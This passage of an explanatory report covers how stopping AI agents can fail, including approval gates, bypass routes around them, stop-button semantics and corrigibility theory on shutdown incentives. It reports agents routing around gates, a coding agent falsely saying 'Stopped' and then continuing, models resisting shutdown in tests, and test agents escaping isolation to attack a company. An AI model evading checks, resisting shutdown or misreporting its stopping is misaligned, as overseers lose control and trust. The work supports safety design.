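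Public bug reports give some support to the test results. The researcher found 13 on the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about runs that continued after cancellation. None described an action that committed while someone was still deciding, and there is no confirmed case of this outside the tests. Users may not notice it, since they would have to compare the time of the action with the time of their decision.

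### A gate outside the framework

The researcher's repair is a separate program, a gate, which every tool has to ask before it acts. The tool sends the name of the run, a key that identifies the action (such as "refund for order 1182"), and whether the action needs approval. The gate makes its checks in this order:

| What the gate finds | Its answer | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has cancelled the run | Refuse | Actions by leftover threads |
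| It has already released this action | Refuse as a duplicate | Repeats after resumption |
| Someone has rejected this action | Refuse | A second attempt at a rejected action |
| The action needs approval | Hold until someone decides | Actions during an approval pause |
| None of the above | Release | – |

The tool performs the action only after a release. A leftover thread can still finish its calculation after a cancellation, but the gate blocks it from sending the result.

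In the payment example, the gate would hold the email only if the developer had also marked emails as needing approval, because it holds single actions and does not freeze the run. If emails were marked, the user would see two approval requests and could reject both. Judging by the random workflows, an approval step directly in front of each action in LangGraph should have the same effect, although in July LangGraph had an open bug that reran a node with two pending approvals after one was answered. The gate's advantage is that one program handles approvals, cancellations and repeats for any framework, and it keeps working when a framework changes.

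The researcher also argues that some such checkpoint is necessary. Suppose a framework runs two actions in parallel, and a person can answer an approval request for one of them only after the round ends. The other action then either commits before the answer, which is the leak, or something delays it until after the answer. If the framework's own schedule delays it, the actions no longer run in parallel. That leaves a checkpoint, independent of the schedule, that each action must pass just before it commits. The argument doesn't require the checkpoint to be in any particular place. A framework could include one, but none of those tested did.

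In the 1,200 live runs, the gate reduced leaks from 215 to zero. It also blocked every violation that the researcher reproduced with the gate in place in the six frameworks. To check that it doesn't interfere with legitimate work, the researcher ran 20 τ-bench conversations with the gate and immediate approval. It released all 20 changes and added about 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that took around 37 seconds. The gate takes about 0.05 milliseconds to answer if it keeps its records in memory, and roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds if it first writes them to disk so that cancellations survive a crash. The longer delay is negligible for a payment but noticeable for a tool that makes thousands of small changes.

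The gate's logic is simple enough for formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically instead of testing examples. The researcher proved that a model of the gate never releases an action twice, releases a rejected action, or releases anything from a cancelled run, and that it holds actions needing approval until someone decides. One tool checked every possible order of events for a small number of runs and actions, about 75 million states, and another proved the underlying rules for any number of runs and actions. Because these proofs cover only the model, the researcher also ran the same 12 million random operations through the model and the real program, and found no difference. The work exposed two bugs that earlier testing had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

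The gate can't recall a payment it has released, even if the bank has not yet answered. If a payment has two stages, such as reserving the money and then collecting it, rejecting the collection leaves the reservation in place. The gate also detects a repeated action only if the key stays the same, so a framework that creates a new key on every attempt would get a new release each time.

### Complete mediation

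The researcher proved that if every side effect waits for a release, the four conditions hold. Security engineers call this assumption *complete mediation*, meaning that every side effect passes through the checkpoint. No proof about the gate can establish the assumption, because it depends on the rest of the system.

The code that connects a tool to the gate is only 22 lines of Python, but developers have to apply it to every tool that can change anything. If they forget one, the agent can use it to bypass the gate. General-purpose tools make this harder. An agent that can run terminal commands can send an email with one, which bypasses a gate on the email tool. To prevent this, the developer would have to put every terminal command through the gate, although most of them are harmless.

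The operating system can catch some omissions. On Linux, an administrator can block a tool's process from connecting to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the network, and somebody notices. Network rules don't cover files that other programs act on, or messages between programs on the same computer. The researcher tested three such routes, and a tool restricted only by network rules could bypass the gate through any of them. Additional operating system rules blocked all three. These rules are specific to Linux, and they can also block legitimate work, such as saving a file.

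Mediation also covers only the developer's own system. If an agent asks a remote agent to reorganize a customer database, only that one request passes through the gate. The remote agent may then make hundreds of changes, and stopping them depends on whoever runs it. The protocols that connect such systems don't guarantee that cancelled work will stop. In A2A, which agents use to give each other tasks, the receiving side tries to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed" (quoted by Zhan and colleagues). Under MCP, a widely used protocol that connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A also has no command that cancels everything, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one.

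### Received, registered, effective, confirmed

Interfaces often use the word "stopped" for any of four different states. A stop is *received* when the message reaches the software that has to act on it, and *registered* when that software has recorded that the run should end. It is *effective* when no further side effect can commit, and *confirmed* when someone has checked this and told the user.

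In August 2026, the workplace chat service Slack announced agent sessions with a stop button in *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (2026). The agent runs on its developer's servers, which Slack doesn't control, so clicking the button sends the developer's application a notice that the user wants to stop, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. The application itself has to end the work, clean up, confirm this to the user and change the displayed status, which doesn't update automatically.

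Slack directly stops only a reply that the agent is still displaying. A user who clicks Stop and sees the text break off could easily conclude that the agent has stopped, even if the application has ignored the notice and is still changing files.

The stop button also depends on the application. Slack's *Agent sessions* explains that it appears only if the developer has signed up for the notices. Otherwise the user sees a loading indicator that she can't click. The button also appears only while the session has the status "processing", which expires after an hour unless the application renews it. Without renewal, an agent that works for longer than that would presumably lose its stop button while it is still running.

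OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its instructions for developers. It monitors some agents that use its models and can block a conversation if an agent seems to be acting against the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an alert with a field called "request_paused". When the field is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but "this does not confirm that execution stopped". OpenAI can refuse to run the model again, but in many applications the tools run on the developer's computers, so the developer's program has to stop sending further actions and must not automatically retry the blocked work.

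The monitoring runs alongside the agent and does not hold actions back, so a harmful action may be complete before OpenAI detects it. Coverage also depends on how an application connects to the model. For some types of request, OpenAI can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically. Requests through an older interface, Chat Completions, get neither alerts nor automatic stops.

Crewroom shows a stop that registered but was not effective. Joshi started a command that took 30 seconds and interrupted the program after four seconds. The program immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and had its full effect. The program sent no new request to the model, so it had stopped the loop but not the work the loop had started. In a single trial with a time limit, a command reported as "timed out after 3s"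 also finished. When Joshi killed the whole program instead, the command ended with it in all three trials.

A false report can cause further harm because the model also reads it. A model told that a payment was "aborted" may reasonably try again when the user resumes the task, and pay twice. Joshi therefore wants programs to tell the model whether an action did not start, did not finish, or has an unknown outcome that the model should check before repeating the action. *Agentao* describes a runtime that gives the model an explicit result for every denied or cancelled call and tells it not to work around a denial. The runtime's cancellation signal reaches only the tools that support it, so a "cancelled" result may be wrong for other tools.

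*Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a forum thread about a December 2025 version of the code editor Cursor, describes such a failure. A user told the agent to stop and then pressed the stop and cancel buttons, but it kept restarting things in the terminal. A reply said that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then immediately begun a new task. The message looked like a confirmation, but it was text generated by the model, and the program had not checked anything.

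The reply called this a critical bug and suggested closing the terminal by hand or restarting Cursor. The user had no further trouble after an update, but a later post in the thread reported the same problem in a newer version. In *Cursor won't stop sometimes*, another user described an agent that paused after repeated clicks on Stop, then started again and changed more files. This user argued that stopping "shouldn't be up to the LLM" and that the button should halt the model. These are a few individual reports without logs, so they can't show how common the problem was or what caused it. Halting the model would not have stopped a command already running in the terminal, which may be why the reply first suggested closing the terminal.

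Anyone who needs to be sure an agent has stopped has to check something other than its replies, such as the list of running processes or the records of the system it was changing. In 15 of 88 test runs of Crewroom, processes that its tools had started were still running one second after the program exited.

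## Corrigibility and the agent's own response to a stop

An external gate blocks actions whatever the model outputs. But many stops also depend on what the agent does, and an agent with enough tools may be able to get around the gate. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They require at least four things of such an agent:

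1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

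The duty to repair or report matters most when the intervention channel can fail. Suppose the part of an email agent's program that receives stop commands crashes while the rest keeps working. Nobody has ordered the agent to stop, so it isn't disobeying anyone by continuing to delete emails. A corrigible agent would tell its owner that the stop command no longer works, so that she knows before she needs it.

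It is safer for an agent to report a fault in its stop mechanism than to repair it, because permission to change the mechanism would also let the agent disable it. Reporting requires only a way to reach a person.

### Obedience and indifference

An obedient agent stops when it receives the order to stop, but obedience doesn't keep it from talking its owner out of giving the order or from starting a second agent that will ignore it. It may also stop when an impostor gives the order.

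An agent is indifferent if it has no preference between being stopped and continuing. In this literature, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that lead to it, which implies nothing about feelings. Soares and colleagues use a simple model to explain why designers might want indifference. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It receives a score U_N for its normal work if they don't press the button, and a score U_S for shutting down if they do.

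Suppose an agent scores 10 for normal work and 2 for shutting down, and the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 6. If it can give up 1 point of normal work to prevent anyone from pressing the button, it gets 9, so it interferes. Raising the shutdown score to 20 reverses the incentive. The agent then expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 20 from getting someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Setting both scores to 10 removes both incentives.

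These values change as the agent works, so Soares and colleagues examine a correction that keeps them equal, a variation on a technique that one of them, Stuart Armstrong, had proposed. If somebody presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

With this correction, the expected value of action a to the agent is E[U_N | no press, a], whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent shuts down when told to and won't give up any expected value to change the chance of a press. But it chooses its earlier actions as if nobody will ever press the button.

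As a result, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery won't make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure the machines respond to a shutdown command, however dangerous they are without one. Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but it still makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles. With the variation, the agent may also try to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It expects 5 from watching the toss, but 10 from building an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, because it counts only the cases in which the button isn't pressed.

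An agent that plans as if nobody will press its stop button also has no reason to repair the button or report that it is broken. This form of indifference therefore does not meet the most important requirement for an unreliable button, which is that the agent help keep it working.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that has a positive reason to keep its off switch. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is u. The human knows u, but the robot doesn't, and its goal is to do what is best for her. It has three options:

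- If it acts without asking, the expected value is E[u].
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a rational human, she allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off when u is negative, so the expected value is E[max(u, 0)].

Deferring is never worse than the other two options, because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0. It is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. The robot has this reason to defer because the human's decision to press the switch is evidence that its action would have been harmful. A robot that treats the human as a random event, like a lightning strike that cuts the power, has no such reason.

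The argument holds only if the human is competent and the robot is uncertain about the value of its action. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth 10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in 20. Deferring is then worth 9.5 and acting 10, so the robot bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

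They also measure the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, as the value of deferring minus the value of its next best option. If its belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(u) is the probability that the human allows an action of value u, and π′(u) is how quickly this probability rises with u. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow u. It shrinks if she often overrules a guess that the robot has good reason to believe.

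A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

### A stop that can fail

The game assumes that the switch always works. To extend it, suppose that the stop fails with probability q, whatever the value of u. If u is positive, the human allows the action and the fault doesn't matter. If u is negative, she tries to stop the robot, but with probability q the action goes ahead anyway. Deferring is then worth

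E[max(u, 0)] − q × E[max(−u, 0)].

Take an action with a 90 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −1,000. E[max(u, 0)] is 9 and E[max(−u, 0)] is 100, so deferring is worth 9 − 100q:

| Chance that the stop fails | Act without asking | Defer | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −91 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −91 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −91 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −91 | −11 | 0 |

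Once q exceeds 0.09, the agent should switch itself off without waiting for an order. If an action is good on average, the agent never has reason to do this, because deferring is then worth more than 0 even if the stop always fails.

The formula also gives the value of repairing the switch. If q is 0.05, the repair raises the value of deferring from 4 to 9, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 5 for it. The indifferent agent that Soares and colleagues describe would give up nothing. An agent that is certain its action is good would also give up nothing, because it expects no harm for the switch to prevent.

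However, the agent needs to know q. If it thinks q is 0.01 when q is really 0.20, it defers believing that deferring is worth 8, when it is actually worth −11. Neither the agent nor its owner can learn q from days when nobody uses the stop.

### When the human knows less than the agent

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

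| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code but doesn't say whether it is old-version or new-version code. The human's best policy is to agree only if she has the new system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An agent that wants exactly what the human wants may therefore bypass her even though she is perfectly rational.

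A more informative request solves the problem in this example. If the assistant says which kind of code it has, the human can allow only the two good combinations, which gives an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without loss. An approval box that shows only "Run this command?" may give an agent less reason to ask.

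However, Garber and colleagues give cases in which the best joint plan has the agent defer less often when the human gets more information, the agent gets less, or the two gain a limited way to communicate. A designer therefore can't assume that adding detail to an approval screen will always make the agent more willing to wait.

Both games treat the human's attention as free. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the original game depend on this. If waiting costs c, deferring beats acting only if

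(1 − q) × E[max(−u, 0)] > c.

Suppose an action has a 99 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −200, and waiting for a human's answer reduces the payoff by 1.5. With a perfect stop, the agent should ask, because the answer prevents an expected loss of 2. If the stop fails half the time, the answer prevents an expected loss of only 1, and the agent should act without asking. An unreliable stop therefore weakens the agent's incentive to defer, as does a slow supervisor, who increases the loss from waiting.

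### What an agent learns from interruptions

An agent can also learn by trial and error to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, the reward for a trip outside averages only about 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

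Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, another standard learning method, isn't, although a small change to Sarsa fixes this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will make the best available choice next, while Sarsa uses the choice the agent actually made, which an interruption may have forced. Orseau and Armstrong leave the question open for policy-search methods, which include the policy-gradient methods developers commonly use to train language models.

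In their model, a registered press of the button interrupts the agent with probability θ. This probability must stay below 1 while the agent is learning, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same situation never finds out what would have happened next, but it must approach 1 over time. For an idealized agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment, one of the proofs sets θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t. With natural logarithms, this agent still ignores about 7 percent of presses after a million steps. For Q-learning, θ can rise faster, so that the agent ignores at most 1 percent of presses after 10,000 visits to the same situation. The outcome at each step is independent, so holding the button down for two steps reduces the chance that the agent ignores it from 7 percent to about 0.5 percent.

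θ describes only the agent. If the rest of the channel delivers a press with probability r, the chance that the stop works is r × θ, and the theorems say nothing about r. A safely interruptible agent also learns to act as if no more interruptions will come. Like the indifferent agent, it has no reason to keep r high.

### Three conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. They divide control over shutdown into three conditions, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates for the off-switch game:

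- *Obedience*: if the human orders a shutdown, the system ends up shut down with certainty.
- *Vigilance*: the human orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect it to be better than letting the agent act.
- *Caution*: an immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least zero.

Together these guarantee that the human can expect the agent to benefit her on balance. *Human Control* also proves that obedience and vigilance are equivalent to non-obstruction. Roughly, non-obstruction means that the human does at least as well as she would with the agent off, even if her preferences change, as long as she remains vigilant. An agent whose shutdowns merely happen to serve her interests doesn't guarantee this.

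No developer can meet the conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution just by training the agent. Obedience here includes a working channel, so a willing agent fails the condition if the command gets lost. Vigilance depends on the human operator, and the Uber operator in Tempe failed that condition by watching a television show. Caution fails for an aircraft in flight if nobody is ready to take the controls.

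Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. A corrigible agent can do more harm than good, for instance if its overseer lets harmful actions through, and a beneficial agent can ignore orders to stop.

### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a more pessimistic result, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out and criticizes. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He makes six assumptions:

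1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
2. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes more.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes that it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backward from them.
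6. It cares about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also summarizes Thornley's argument that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

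Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. For an AI agent, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason not to defy the request, which contradicts the sixth assumption. Thorstad grants that it may be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but he thinks this is far from showing that agents would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told them not to.

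This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what agents will do once they have received and understood a request to stop. It is weaker before the request, because an agent that expects to do more good by continuing may still make it less likely that anyone will ask it to stop. If the channel is unreliable, the agent might only have to leave a fault in place to do this.

Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down or move to other states. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For each such function that favors shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and another state gives an equally likely function that favors the other state. With enough other states, the probability of shutdown becomes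 arbitrarily small. Thorstad replies that models do generalize from their training, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. His reply undermines the assumption of equal likelihood, but it doesn't show that models generalize well to shutdown requests.

Thorstad describes a contrived test in which the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the three leading models that another team tested. Thorstad cites no rate from a realistic setting.

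Thornley proposed a way around the theorem, which is to give the agent preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent tries to do as well as it can in the time it has, but doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds where they collected coins. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

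Thorstad thinks this approach sacrifices too much. In his example, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins, but it does so only half the time, however many coins are waiting, which is a real loss if nobody wants the agent to stop. The approach also gives the agent no obvious reason to repair a broken stop mechanism, since a repair mainly affects how long the agent can run.

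### Putting shutdown above every task

Benavoli and colleagues respond to Thornley by making compliance with the shutdown instruction outrank everything else. A large fixed bonus for compliance isn't enough. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30, an agent that can finish four tasks by evading shutdown would gain 120, so it would resist. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus the value of any task is still infinity, so the agent couldn't tell a good task from a bad one.

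Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic ranking instead. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task's value only to break ties. It shuts down if the human says so, stays on if she doesn't, and does its job as well as it can within those limits. They recommend building this ranking into the agent, because an agent that learns from examples of human preferences may get it wrong. If the examples don't record whether the human wanted a shutdown, for instance, the agent may simply learn that shutdown is usually good or usually bad.

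The proof assumes that the instruction reaches the agent intact. Benavoli and colleagues allow for errors in the human's judgments about tasks but not in her shutdown instruction, because they consider it simple enough for her to get right. They also rely on "surrounding infrastructure" to bring the system to a safe state, such as a qualified pilot who takes over when the autopilot switches off. At Nagoya, however, a crew regained control but couldn't recover the aircraft.

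A noisy channel would make strict priority harder to apply. Suppose the agent receives a garbled message that has a 40 percent chance of being a stop command. If its top priority is to match the human's instruction, it continues, because the message is probably not a stop command. Even severe possible harm would not change that decision, because avoiding harm ranks lower. Strict priority for a working channel could also make the agent check the channel endlessly, since even a tiny gain in reliability would outrank all useful work. Soares and colleagues warned of this when they considered an agent that preserves its shutdown behavior "at all costs".

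Nayebi ranks five goals: waiting for the human's decision, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Each is weighted heavily enough that the goals below it can't outweigh it. In a single round of the off-switch game, an agent that follows this ranking always waits for the human. If it learns the goals imperfectly or plans badly, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the size of the errors. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, although it is possible to decide whether the agent will do so within a limited period.

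Nayebi's model includes a variable for whether the off switch works. It equals 1 if an order to switch off leads to one of the "off" states. But the model defines these states to include every state that can follow such an order. As written, the variable is therefore always 1, so the model can't represent a broken switch.

Counting only states in which the agent has really stopped would correct this but expose another problem. The agent loses points for any change in the predicted chance that a shutdown will succeed, so it loses as much for repairing a switch, which raises the chance from 50 to 100 percent, as for damaging one, which lowers it from 100 to 50. This contradicts Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent repair safety measures. Penalizing only decreases would permit repairs but give the agent no reason to make them.

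### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes an AI whose main goal is to be shut down. It would do useful work only because it can't reach its off switch, or because its developers promise to shut it down in return. If it became more capable than its developers expected, it would reach the switch and turn itself off.

Conitzer's design has two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability lets the AI escape from it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button is just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. For example, the developers could guard against unrestricted internet access by setting up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits.

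Conitzer proves informally that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous AI, provided that four conditions hold:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI with abilities between the two before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

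He calls these assumptions strong and uses them to show how much could go wrong. For instance, developers might overlook a dangerous ability or respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox.

This proposal depends heavily on the button working. If pressing it doesn't shut the AI down, Conitzer warns, the AI may press it repeatedly or acquire resources to make sure the press worked. The exact goal also matters. An AI whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose only goal is to be off may look for a more destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

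### Does a corrigible agent make the channel safe?

One might argue that a corrigible agent solves the problem of unreliable channels:

1. A corrigible agent stops when it receives a stop command.
2. It keeps the means of stopping it in order, by repairing or reporting faults.
3. A stop command will therefore reach it whenever someone needs to send one.
4. A stop will therefore work.

The first premise is true by definition, but it covers only the agent's own conduct. A corrigible agent can't recall a payment that a bank has accepted, and it may be unable to end a process that doesn't respond to cancellation.

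The second premise holds only for faults that the agent can detect. An agent could test whether its program still checks for stop commands, but it can't tell that its owner's phone has no signal or that she is mistaken about which button ends the run. One failure can also remove both the agent's corrigible disposition and the warning. If an agent is corrigible only because of an instruction in its context, compaction could remove that instruction, as it removed Summer Yue's ask-first rule.

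Even if the agent detected every technical fault, the third step wouldn't follow, because someone still has to notice the problem and decide to act. If each of the seven steps from the start of this text works 99 percent of the time, and one of them is the agent's response, making that response perfect raises the chance of a successful stop only from about 93 to 94 percent.

Fault reports can help more than that. If a stop would fail 12 percent of the time, and the agent's reports lead people to repair half of these faults in advance, the failure rate falls to 6 percent. That is enough to make deferring worthwhile again in the earlier example with the possible loss of 1,000. So corrigibility improves the channel most when it leads the agent to look for faults before anyone needs the stop.

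### Does an external stop make corrigibility unnecessary?

The opposite argument relies on the gate:

1. Every side effect passes through an external gate.
2. After a stop, the gate blocks further side effects, whatever the model outputs.
3. The agent can't alter the gate or mislead the person who operates it.
4. Blocking further side effects is enough to prevent harm.
5. The agent's own disposition to accept a stop therefore doesn't matter.

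The second premise is the easiest to defend, since the gate is conventional software that engineers can test and partly verify. The first, complete mediation, is harder to achieve when an agent has general-purpose tools. How much a gap matters depends on the agent. Suppose an agent can act through 100 routes, and one of them bypasses the gate. An agent that chooses routes without regard to the gate will use that route for about 1 percent of its actions, but an agent trying to get around the gate needs to find it only once. This supports Soares and colleagues' view that it is "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

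An agent can break through a barrier without opposing a stop. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test got around measures meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. Of these, 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, so an external stop worked, but only after the agents had compromised the company's systems.

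The third premise fails if the agent can mislead its overseer. Even a perfect gate doesn't help if the agent tells her that everything is fine and she therefore never uses it. Soares and colleagues' ban on deception and Nayebi's requirement of truthfulness address this risk. A gate on side effects can address it only if it also checks what the agent says.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the task. An email agent can usually stop at once. But Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent is operating heavy machinery on a building site, an immediate halt could endanger people nearby. Someone or something has to bring the machines to a safe stop, and the agent may be the only one able to do it in time.

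The argument is nearly right for a limited agent with a few well-guarded tools. Soares and colleagues agree that making simple agents shut down is straightforward, and a gate reduces performance far less than Thorstad expects some methods of making agents corrigible to. The argument becomes less convincing as agents gain more tools and better understand the systems that contain them.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a human wants from her behavior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the agent even if its designers have made large mistakes elsewhere. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, which could be enough for the agent to report a fault without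 making it check the module endlessly. An agent that is wrongly certain of its goals may lack even that incentive, so the module has to work without the agent's help.

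## Fail-safe defaults and safe states when the command does not arrive

Even a perfectly corrigible agent can't obey a stop command that never reaches it, so designers can decide in advance what a system does when no command arrives. A system is *fail-safe* if losing power, signal or command is enough to put it in a safe state. A *safe state* is one in which people can leave the system alone without it causing further harm.

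With most stop buttons, the system runs until it receives a stop signal, so a cut wire leaves it running. The alternative is a system that runs only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, so a cut wire stops it. The wire is no more reliable in this design, but its failure causes an unnecessary stop instead of a missed one. This is an improvement if stopping causes little disruption, but not if stopping is dangerous.

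### Air brakes, dead man's handles and watchdogs

On the first trains with air brakes, the driver braked by sending compressed air through a pipe to every car. If the train broke in two, the rear cars had no brakes. George Westinghouse's automatic brake, introduced in the 1870s, made a loss of pressure the signal to brake. The locomotive keeps the pipe full of compressed air, which also fills a reservoir on each car. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car lets air from the reservoir into a cylinder that presses the brake shoes against the wheels. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, so a broken pipe also applies the brakes. Perez notes that the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893.

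The brakes also have to stay on. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves and left one locomotive running to supply air to the locomotives' own brakes, which, unlike the automatic brakes, needed constant pressure to hold. Firefighters shut the engine down while dealing with a fire, and the air slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

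A *dead man's control* is a handle or pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. If he releases it, the power cuts off and the brakes come on. This protects passengers if the driver collapses, but only if his body releases the control. Near Waterfall, Australia, in January 2003, a driver apparently had a heart attack and his weight kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve, killing him and six passengers. Many railways therefore also require the driver to press a button at intervals, which he can't do if he is unconscious.

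A *watchdog timer* does the same for a computer. A separate circuit counts down, and a working program has to reset it regularly. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer or cuts the power to whatever the computer controls. A watchdog can't detect a program that does the wrong thing but keeps resetting the timer. Restarting may also be the wrong response for an agent, because it could resume the job that somebody was trying to stop.

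Computers on a network often exchange *heartbeats*, short messages sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still working. If an agent sends heartbeats to its owner, she can tell from their absence that something is wrong, but this does not stop the agent. The absence of heartbeats can stop the agent if her control program sends them to the agent's program and the agent's program still checks for them.

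### A permission that lasts 60 seconds

Expiring credentials move this check out of the agent's program. A credential is the password or digital token that an agent presents to a service such as a mail server. If a token has an expiry time, the service checks that time against its own clock at every request and refuses any made after it, whatever condition the agent is in. The owner's control program has to keep issuing new tokens for the agent to continue working.

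Suppose a permission lasts 60 seconds and the control program renews it every 20 seconds. If the link fails just after a renewal, the agent can act for up to 60 more seconds. If the link fails just before the next renewal is due, the agent has 40 seconds left. An agent that makes 2 changes a second can therefore make 80 to 120 changes after the link fails.

Shortening the period reduces this number but causes more false stops. Suppose the link drops ten times a day for 35 seconds, and the control program keeps trying to renew the permission until it succeeds:

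| Permission lasts | Renewed every | Most changes after the link is lost | False stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 60 seconds | 360 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 120 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 | 10 |

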